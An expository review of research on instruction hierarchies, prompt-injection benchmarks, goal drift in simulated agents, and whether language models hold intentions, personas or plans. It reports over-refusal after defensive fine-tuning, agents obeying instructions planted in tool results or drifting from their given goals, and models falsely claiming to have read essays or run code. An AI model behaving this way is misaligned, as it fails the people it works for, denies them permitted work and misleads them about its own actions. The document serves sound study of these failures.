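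But the model had not learned to go by the source of a text. Swapping the system and user texts hardly changed its output, so it was apparently treating certain types of task as instructions wherever they appeared. Training on swapped examples reduced this problem, but the model also relied on how close an instruction was to the start of the prompt. Adding general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction cut the model's success against one kind of attack from 100 percent to below 50 percent. Adding them after the main instruction did much less harm.

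A Transformer receives a number for each token's position. Changing only these numbers, and not the words, produced a similar effect, which is good evidence that the model was using position as a cue. Leaving a gap in the numbering between the system and user texts helped the model tell them apart.

Developers want models to rank instructions by source, usually with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. Models should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher ones. Geng and colleagues tested this with 1,200 simple conflicts, such as a system prompt that required at least ten sentences and a user who asked for fewer than five. Without a conflict, the six models followed such constraints 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the models obeyed the system prompt only 10 to 46 percent of the time on average.

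Stating the ranking in words worked much better. Llama 3.1 70B followed the higher-ranked constraint 14 percent of the time when only its place in the system prompt gave it priority. When the prompt also labeled the two constraints and included guidance on which to follow, the rate rose to 76 percent with the guidance in the system prompt and 80 percent with it in the user's message. The model could therefore apply a ranking that the markers alone did not convey.

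Those models date from 2024, and many newer ones do far better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system prompt. In others, a tool result, such as an email or web page, contained an instruction the user had not given. Overall scores ranged from 33 to 98 percent. The table shows how often five of the models followed the higher-ranked instruction, with and without a detailed warning about instructions in tool results.

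| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result, no warning | User against tool result, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 31.0 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8 | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

When the conflicting instruction came from a tool result, the models protected private information in 80 percent of cases on average, but kept to the required format or language in only 50 percent. This is possibly because an instruction to leak data looks like the attacks in security training, while "answer in French" looks like an ordinary request. If so, the models recognize attacks partly by their content rather than their source.

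Training can make a model much better at ranking conflicting instructions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (*IH-Challenge*, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts with reinforcement learning, which raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its score against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 64 to 88 percent.

A model can also score high by refusing everything that looks suspicious. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to resist attacks, and it then refused 99.8 percent of requests when the user told it to ignore its constraints. It also refused 99.2 percent, up from 74 percent before the fine-tuning, when that instruction came from the system prompt, where the developer is entitled to lift the constraints. To prevent such refusals, Guo and colleagues added to the training data harmless requests that looked forbidden. Their model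 handled almost all such requests correctly, up from 79 percent.

Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on tool results shows that a model can keep instructions apart from other text without a separate channel for them, at least on this test. Because all the text shares one channel, the model has to learn how to rank instructions against other text, and how well it learns this depends heavily on post-training.

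### A model's own output as evidence

The writers of the training text often knew things that they didn't state, so their words were evidence of those things. A sentence that the model itself has sampled provides no such evidence. Ortega and colleagues show the errors that result when a model treats both kinds of text as evidence.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. But if the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. The chosen box always held the prize in its training data, so the model predicts a prize with certainty when the true probability is one half.

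The error can persist despite evidence against it. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model imitating this expert happens to choose machine 3 and wins nothing. The table shows the probability, calculated from these figures, that machine 3 is the best one.

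| Stage | Choice treated as the expert's | Choice treated as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After machine 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

In the middle column, choosing machine 3 multiplies the odds in its favor by six, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. The loss then divides those odds by three, so the model gives machine 3 twice the odds it did before it played. Each further loss on the same machine doubles the odds again.

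Ortega and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of this game three times. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run and on an inferior one in the other two. In one of those two runs, it played an inferior machine in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. The model found the best machine in all three runs when it learned only from the payouts.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. For an action a followed by an observation o, the two ways of updating are:

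- action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and do(a) means that the model chose a without knowing θ. The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the chance that an expert would have chosen a, so the model can learn from the results of its action but not from the action itself.

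A model can learn to make this distinction if it acts during training and an expert who knows θ then shows what it should have done. A fixed corpus can't provide such corrections because it records what writers did in their own situations, not what they would have done after a model's mistake. It also usually omits the private knowledge behind their choices.

A customer might ask a model what is on a menu that isn't in the prompt. If the model samples "Cheeseburgers are on the menu", it may then predict text as if the writer had read the menu. A model can lose a goal in the same way, because θ includes the writer's intention. If a model writing a formal report happens to produce a joke, the joke is evidence that the writer wanted a humorous piece, which makes another joke more likely. The effect should be small when the rest of the prompt leaves little doubt about θ. If the prompt included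 the menu, for example, a wrong guess would change later predictions very little.

Base models seem to process their own text like anyone else's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of Llama 3.1 70B's predictions as it read responses to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other assistants. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. After post-training, the model's entropy was much lower on its own responses than on the others, while the base model's was nearly the same on both. Post-trained models therefore have some information about which text is theirs. But low entropy only shows that a model is more certain of the next token, and the model may still treat its own claims as evidence.

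Errors also compound in long tasks, even when a model has all the information it needs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first step, but Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without thinking, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

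To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a step as correct if it added the right number, even to a wrong total, so an old mistake did not automatically make later steps wrong. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even after an error-free history, which suggests that length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The effect of these errors was no smaller in larger models, but it mostly disappeared in models that generated thinking before answering.

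Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training to predict the most likely continuation. In a human document, a column of wrong sums is a sign of a careless writer, who will probably make more mistakes. In Ortega's formula, θ would then include the writer's reliability. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it does show that the errors in the history helped cause the later ones.

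### Goal drift

Agents are models that work through a task over many steps, using tools and reading the results. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal during such a task. An obvious explanation is that as the text grows, the goal gets farther back and more tokens compete for attention with those that state it.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt gave an agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, the agent could buy and sell stocks for one quarter. News articles and stakeholder emails pressured it toward a competing goal, such as profit, without any direct instruction to change goals. The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks serving its goal, compared with its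 share without the pressure. A drop from 80 to 60 percent, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores were 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt also told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

A stronger prompt did not prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a step toward its main goal of reducing emissions, and then to return to that goal. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest condition, however, it failed to sell a few that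 it already held. All the models drifted more by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying them.

To look for the cause, the researchers then replaced the text of the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. This produced much less drift in nearly every case, so distance alone could not explain the results. But attention may easily give little weight to a repeated token, so this does not rule out competition from long stretches of meaningful text.

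In another test, Arike and colleagues kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with a meaningless sentence. The more often this sentence appeared, the more the agents drifted, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of earlier replies. Models that drifted more in this test also tended to drift more in the original runs, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. An agent that copied the meaningless sentence couldn't use its trading tools, which automatically counted as drift, so the test measured a tendency to copy and not a preference for the competing goal.

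### Drift from another agent's history

Newer agents resist the original pressure but can continue drifting if their history already contains drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini drifted again over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit for lower emissions, but the newer models hardly drifted.

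The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally continued the drift. Models that used thinking drifted less, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The newer models had kept to the goal when the history was their own, so this result supports the idea that agents copy patterns.

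Continuing the history may not always be a mistake. An agent that sees a firm move into green stocks over 30 quarters might reasonably infer that management has changed its policy. But the system prompt still stated the profit goal, and results varied a lot between runs of the same model, which suggests that small differences in the text determined the outcome.

Some of the measured drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini fell short of the goal until the system prompt said that its budget included the stocks it already held, and then met it consistently. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, nearly all the newer models recovered from a drifting history. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio.

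In another experiment, the researchers reversed the goal by editing the system prompt after 15 quarters. The edit made it look as if the agent had been ignoring its instructions from the beginning. When run without thinking, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new one. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

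Another test suggests that drift isn't just a failure to rank the system prompt above later text. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it drifted in several of the other experiments. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed. But the test covered only one conflict, about investment goals, and a version of Qwen3-235B had the lowest overall score in McCauley and colleagues' much broader test. The result is therefore better evidence that one ranking test can't predict drift than that ranking and drift are unrelated.

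### Drift that levels off

Drift does not always increase during a conversation. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of small and medium-sized models with those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reference for goal-following behavior. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), where q is the tested model's probability for a token and p is GPT-4.1's. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

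In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user made requests that were increasingly incompatible with those instructions, such as adding a personal anecdote. The divergence rose and fell over eight turns but did not keep growing. It also stayed within a fairly narrow range in simulated conversations with shops and airlines, where the tested model played a customer with a fixed goal.

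The researchers explain this with a restoring force that pulls a model back when it has strayed. As evidence, they fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

change = a + b × current divergence

A negative b means that high divergence tends to fall, and the divergence should settle at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so it should settle at 20.4. But b would also be negative without any restoring force. If the divergence at each turn were a random draw around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and b would be about −1. Without reminders, the fitted values of b ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. The data therefore show that drift did not build up over eight turns, but they do not show that a restoring force was present.

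Reminding the model of its goal usually helped, but only modestly and not in every case. Restating the goal twice during the customer conversations lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent. Average scores from a language model that graded the replies from 1 to 5 rose from between 2.7 and 2.9 to between 3.3 and 3.4. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the level for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

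These results are compatible with the trading experiments because the conditions were very different. Eight turns contain few examples of the wrong behavior to copy, while the trading agents had up to 64 steps of pursuing another goal in their history. A reminder puts the goal back among the most recent tokens but leaves those examples in place. None of the three drift studies tested whether reminders could overcome a history that long.

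## Whether language models represent intentions

Studies of goal drift compare a model's output with a goal that researchers wrote into its prompt, so they do not show whether the model ever represented that goal as something to achieve. Hallucination raises a similar doubt, because a lie, an honest mistake and a sentence produced with no intent to inform or deceive can have the same wording.

### Learning from text alone

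Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They call the observable words "form" and define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where a speaker can use the expression e to convey the communicative intent i. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. A corpus contains the expressions but not the intents, so in their view a model cannot learn from it how the two are related.

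Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English, but is very good at statistics, taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in one speaker's place, which works for small talk. When the other speaker sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages got that reply before, and she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same emergency, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

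By their definition of meaning, the octopus in the story has not learned meaning, however well it replies. They also predict that it will eventually fail to pass as a person, because people keep finding new things to say and it would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This prediction has held up poorly, because networks can learn rules that cover cases they have never seen, and web text, unlike the islanders' small talk, includes a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons.

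Current assistants are not a clean test of Bender and Koller's argument, though, because many also train on images, human ratings or the results of running code, and Bender and Koller exempt systems that get such information. They also accept that unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs, could teach a model something about what code does, provided that its developers equip it to interpret them. This is a large concession, because ordinary web text contains many similar pairs, such as exercises with worked solutions, and pretraining uses them without developers specially equipping the model to interpret them.

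A 2021 paper by Bender and other colleagues, known for calling language models "stochastic parrots", concluded that when one side of an exchange has no meaning, the reader's "comprehension of the implicit meaning is an illusion" (quoted in Stone and Stojnić, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). The 2021 paper also attributes the lack of meaning to the training text, whose many authors share no coherent viewpoint.

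### Whether words need an intention behind them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the strongest version of this view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Their case for the first premise starts with ambiguity. Sita sees something in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though her listeners naturally took her to mean the baseball bat. Her intention seems to have determined which of the two words spelled "bat" she used.

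Hattiangadi and Schoubye give two arguments for the second premise, but neither is convincing as a description of a Transformer. The first is that a model receives the same vector for "bat" whichever meaning the writer had in mind. This is true only at the start. Attention then brings in context, so by the later layers the activity at "bat" can differ between a cave and a cricket match. The second argument is that training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any beliefs a model has must be about which tokens follow which. But a training objective doesn't limit what a network represents in order to meet it. The loss in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments was defined without reference to people, yet lowering it required the model to link each person's name to that person's university.

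Some philosophers reject the first premise instead. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe their argument, imagine a student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano and repeats the claim. It is false, because Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. A language model picks up names from the same community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name also takes an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name Napoleon and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, and so is not talking about the emperor when using the name for the pet.

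*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another defense, which the philosopher Grindrod bases on the function of words. Grindrod argues that a model's words are about the world if the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper objects that this still would not show that the model uses the mapping intentionally, so the argument gives no grounds for crediting the model with a mind.

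Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as three statements that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, because people's words can mean something they did not have in mind. In their example, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor doesn't know that the patient he has in mind has swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. A nurse who treats the wrong patient at the wrong time has still followed the instruction.

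This solution suits the study of hallucination. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to choose among her essays. ChatGPT told her it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that were not in the essays. To call those quotations false, we have to assume that the sentences have their ordinary meaning, but not that ChatGPT intended anything by them. Researchers can therefore study hallucination without settling whether language models have intentions. To explain a goal-control failure, however, they have to say whether the system had a goal to lose.

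Stone and Stojnić doubt that post-training instills intentions. It scores whole replies by how much human raters would like them, and nothing guarantees that a high score goes to any particular message. For example, a system might have learned to prefer replies that begin with "Yes", regardless of what follows. A person who intends to do something commits to it and stops considering incompatible options, whereas an optimized system produces whatever text scores best. These are good reasons not to assume that training instills intentions, but they concern the training signal, and a network can develop internal structure that the signal doesn't directly reward.

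### Indifference to truth

Other philosophers object to the word "hallucination". Hallucinating means misperceiving the world, and lying means hiding what one believes about it, so both terms imply some contact with the facts. These philosophers prefer "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that the term fits whether or not a model has intentions. A model without intentions does not intend to tell the truth. Any intentions a model does have come from its training, which aims at plausible text, and its statements are often true only because people's statements often are.

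The same process produces a language model's true sentences and its false ones, which talk of hallucination hides. In the example with 100 birthdays, the model sampled from its probabilities whether or not it had learned the date.

We can infer little about a system's accuracy from its lack of intentions. A thermometer has none, yet its readings depend on the temperature. Accuracy depends on whether the truth, or something that usually goes with it, affects the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known answers helped determine whether the model answered or declined, and probes can predict, imperfectly, whether an answer is right. Networks trained to predict the next token are partly sensitive to truth, even though the training objective does not measure it.

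Some versions of the argument depend on whether the system checks a statement before giving it to the user, rather than on attitudes. By that standard, the criticism does not apply to an assistant that looks up a date in a database, but it may apply to the same assistant when it answers from memory. This standard is more useful to developers because they can change whether a system checks its statements.

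### Inferring an author's beliefs and aims

Andreas accepts that a language model as a whole has no communicative intent, but argues that it can model an author's intent. On this account, models predicting text sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author and of the people it mentions, and these representations then shape the output, much as a person's state of mind shapes what they say.

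The three terms come from the belief-desire-intention model of agents. A belief B can be a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, and a desire D a ranking of possible future states. From these, an agent forms an intention I about how to reach a state it prefers. If the plan is to tell someone something, the result is an utterance U. A corpus contains only the utterances, so a language model learns an approximation of

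P(U) = Σ P(U | I) × P(I | B, D) × P(B, D)

where the sum covers all possible beliefs, desires and intentions. The hidden variable θ in Ortega and colleagues' formula plays the same role. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". The belief is false and rare, so the model cannot have seen many continuations. To predict a plausible one, it needs some idea of what else a person who believed this would believe.

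Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type wrote about a third of the 10,000 articles. Each article listed ten propositions by one author and did not indicate the author's type. Andreas trained an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, to predict these articles.

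The trained network mostly generated articles that kept to one author's beliefs. Thirty-one percent fitted type A, 33 percent type B, and the remaining 36 percent only type O. A linear probe that read the network's activity at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98 percent of new articles, which may be close to the best possible result. If the two sets of propositions are equally large and don't overlap, and each proposition is one token, an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the first five propositions from the same set and looking like a type A or B author. Even a perfect reasoner would misclassify those articles, which make up about 2 percent of the total.

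The probe supports C1. To test C2, Andreas started the network from its average internal state on type A articles. It then generated type A text 89 percent of the time and type O text the rest of the time. So the network had a state that worked like an author's beliefs within an article, although it had no consistent beliefs across articles. The experiment shows that next-token training can produce such a state in an artificial setting with three kinds of author, but not how well a Transformer does this with text from the web, where every author is different and has aims as well as beliefs.

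Andreas cites earlier experiments as evidence from real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing its value made the network generate praise or complaints. In 2021, Li and colleagues studied two pretrained Transformers, BART and T5, on text adventures and simple laboratory instructions. Probes recovered the state of objects in the text with up to 97 percent accuracy, including facts the text only implied. When the researchers edited the representation of a full beaker so that it represented an empty one, the model never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out.

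The beaker result is some evidence against the octopus argument, since the models had learned from text what follows from a beaker being empty. Bender and Koller could still answer that the models had learned about descriptions of beakers rather than real beakers. The sentiment neuron is closer to an intention, but the intention to praise a product is simple, and neither experiment shows that a model represents a plan.

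### A more truthful author

The evidence on desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin and colleagues wrote so that the most common answer on the web is wrong. Andreas reports that models given an ordinary question-and-answer prompt were truthful about 38 percent of the time, and that larger models did worse than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues then changed the apparent author of the answers. When the prompt attributed them to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to be truthful, the truthful share rose to 58 percent. A prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to below 20 percent.

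None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so missing knowledge cannot explain a gap of almost 40 points. The model must have been able to produce many of the true answers that it did not give under the conspiracy prompt. However, TruthfulQA also counts a refusal to answer as truthful, so part of the professor prompt's advantage may come from more refusals. Even with that prompt, the model was wrong 42 percent of the time.

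Those figures date from 2022. Post-training has since reduced errors of this kind, so users no longer need to invent a professor to avoid them. Later research has found a possible mechanism. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues (2025) on "persona vectors", patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits, including a propensity to hallucinate. Adding a trait's vector to a model's activity causes the corresponding behavior, and training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can strengthen or weaken it.

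### Why the inference fails

The grilled cheese story shows that a model can lose track of the author within two sentences. Andreas first blames the training data. Documents aren't labeled with their authors' beliefs and aims, so the model has to discover these hidden variables by itself, and systems that learn this way often settle on the wrong ones. Research on learning grammar from plain text had the same problem, and a few dozen labeled examples helped a lot. Andreas therefore suggests labeling even a small number of documents this way.

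Another limit is that the model performs a fixed number of steps per token, so a single pass cannot carry out the open-ended search that planning programs use. Andreas also worried that prompts of a few thousand tokens were too short to describe an agent fully. Prompts can now be longer, but the drift experiments suggest that a long history can itself cause a model to lose track of its goal.

A model also differs from a person, who usually has something in mind before starting a sentence. Andreas points out that a model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs. Its own sampled words then become evidence about the speaker, as in Ortega and colleagues' examples, so a first sentence that suggests the wrong narrator could explain the grilled cheese story. Later work on planning inside models suggests that they may sometimes look ahead.

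### Simulated characters, the assistant and the network

To say that a language model has goals can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model simulates agents that have goals, that post-training has given the assistant a character whose goals stay the same across conversations, or that the network has goals of its own, which it would pursue whichever character it was writing. Andreas's evidence supports only the first.

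Murray Shanahan and colleagues took a similar position in 2023, when they proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, we can say what the character believes or wants without attributing beliefs or wants to the network. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic build on such work in their persona selection model. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and add that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, so its traits largely explain the behavior they see.

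Much of the evidence concerns what models learn from narrow training. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple requests also began to express a wish to harm people. The persona account explains this by saying that a character who writes such code unprompted is likely to be malicious. It also explains why the effect disappears when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, because the character is then just following instructions. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of this.

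Internal evidence also supports the idea that post-training selects an existing character. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. But the character is not perfectly stable. Emotional conversations, for example, could move a model away from the Assistant along this direction, and its behavior became less like an assistant's.

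Sometimes the model stops playing the character entirely. Claude Opus 4.5 received a message containing only "{prompt}", which a programmer might write to mark a gap in a template. It replied with many lines of Python, apparently because the conversation looked like part of a computer program. This is a goal-control failure in which the model did what it was pretrained to do and continued the most likely document.

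The account is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues discuss errors that no normal person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They suggest that the network is trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability, like an author who unknowingly gives a character a false line. This explanation is reasonable for miscounted letters, because the model may lack information about how the word is spelled. But if every human-like error counts as evidence for the persona and every strange error is attributed to the network's limits, errors alone cannot test the account.

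Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe several alternatives. At one extreme, the network is a simulator with no aims, like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. At the other, it has alien aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. In between, it might contain a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. Such a mechanism could favor whichever character keeps users talking, even if none of the characters had that goal.

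One experiment is difficult to fit into the simplest version of the theory. The prompt was a user's message that proposed a coin flip and broke off just before the result. If the coin landed heads, the assistant would solve a probability problem, and if it landed tails, the assistant would help poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had changed the network's predictions even when it was predicting the user's words. The experiment does not show whether the network acquired preferences of its own or whether the Assistant's preferences affect its predictions of other text.

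Reinforcement learning could in principle produce goals without a persona. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so any goals they pursue did not come from imitating people. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like characters, although they saw no clear sign of this in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

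It is also unclear what would count as evidence of a network's own goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares models with animals. If we assume that a dog wants food, we can work out what it believes from where it looks for food. We know much less about what a language model wants, if anything. In an ordinary conversation, it also only makes statements, so when two of them conflict, we can't use its other actions to tell which one it believes.

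### What each view predicts about hallucination

If a model only reproduces patterns of wording, its accuracy should depend on how often and how consistently the training text states a fact. Much of the evidence on rare facts and repeated errors fits this view. The Professor Smith effect is also consistent with it, because a prompt that sounds like a professor makes textbook wording more likely. To test whether a model is responding to the wording or to an author it has inferred, researchers have to change its internal representation while keeping the words the same, as Andreas did in the toy encyclopedia.

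If models infer what kind of author wrote a text, a prompt that suggests an informed and careful writer should reduce false statements, but only when the model has the relevant fact in its weights. When it doesn't, an accurate inference about the author can make a false statement more likely. For example, someone who writes a biography usually knows the subject's date of birth. A model that correctly infers this will predict a specific date in the next few words and produce one even when the correct date isn't in its weights, so it hallucinates because it has represented the writer's intention correctly.

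The persona account extends the same mismatch to assistants. A character known for being knowledgeable is likely to answer whether or not the network has stored the answer. The account also predicts false statements that suit a human character and don't involve rare facts. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Both claims would be plausible coming from a human character.

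Fine-tuning should also affect the character. If developers train an assistant to give confident answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support, it should become more like someone who makes things up, even on unrelated subjects. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts damaged other answers, but much of the damage looked like lost memory, so their result does not clearly favor this explanation. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same unsupported answers, with prompts that ask only one copy to guess. If the persona account is right, that copy should hallucinate less afterward than the other.

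A mechanism that switches between characters could produce a different kind of falsehood. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob for those questions. Bob's "I don't know" would be sincere even though the network still holds the answer, so a test for signs of a lying character would find none.

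If the network had goals of its own, it should make false statements most often where they serve those goals, for example where a confident answer earns a higher score from a grader. It should also keep making them when the prompt calls for a different character. But an assistant character that is eager to please would make many of the same statements, so the pattern of errors in ordinary use is not enough to determine whether the network's own goals or the character is responsible.

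## Evidence of plans and goals inside models

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on a particular sound. A language model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the last word first and write the rest of the line to fit it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it used.

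### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to choose earlier words that prepare for the later one (backward planning). Andreas's account has the same two parts, an inferred aim and its effect on the text, but a planned word is much easier to check than an aim.

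The backward condition excludes cases in which a model represents a later word but doesn't use it to choose the words before it. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is", which the model would write whatever the capital was called. Smaller models in the Qwen3 family showed this gap when given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". They could work out the number but still produced ungrammatical phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

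A successful probe does not show that a model has a plan. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its numbers several steps ahead, although the model needs only the last number to produce the next. A probe can also read information that the model never uses. Suppose the first line of a poem ends in "fright" and the newline token after it attends to that word. The activations at the newline will then contain the "-ight" sound, and a probe may correctly predict that the next line will end in "night", even if no later computation uses those activations. To show that there is a plan, researchers have to change the representation and check that both the last word and the words leading up to it change to match.

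### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the tool they used to trace its default refusal. The first line of the couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

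When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, and "like a" disappeared. That phrase suits a comparison with an animal, and the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons just before Haiku wrote "like". In a related test, the researchers suppressed both rhymes and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline token.

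They also injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 percent of the time. In one poem, the first line was "The silver moon casts its gentle light" and Haiku's usual second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it mentions a meadow, which the original didn't, so the injected feature influenced more than the final word.

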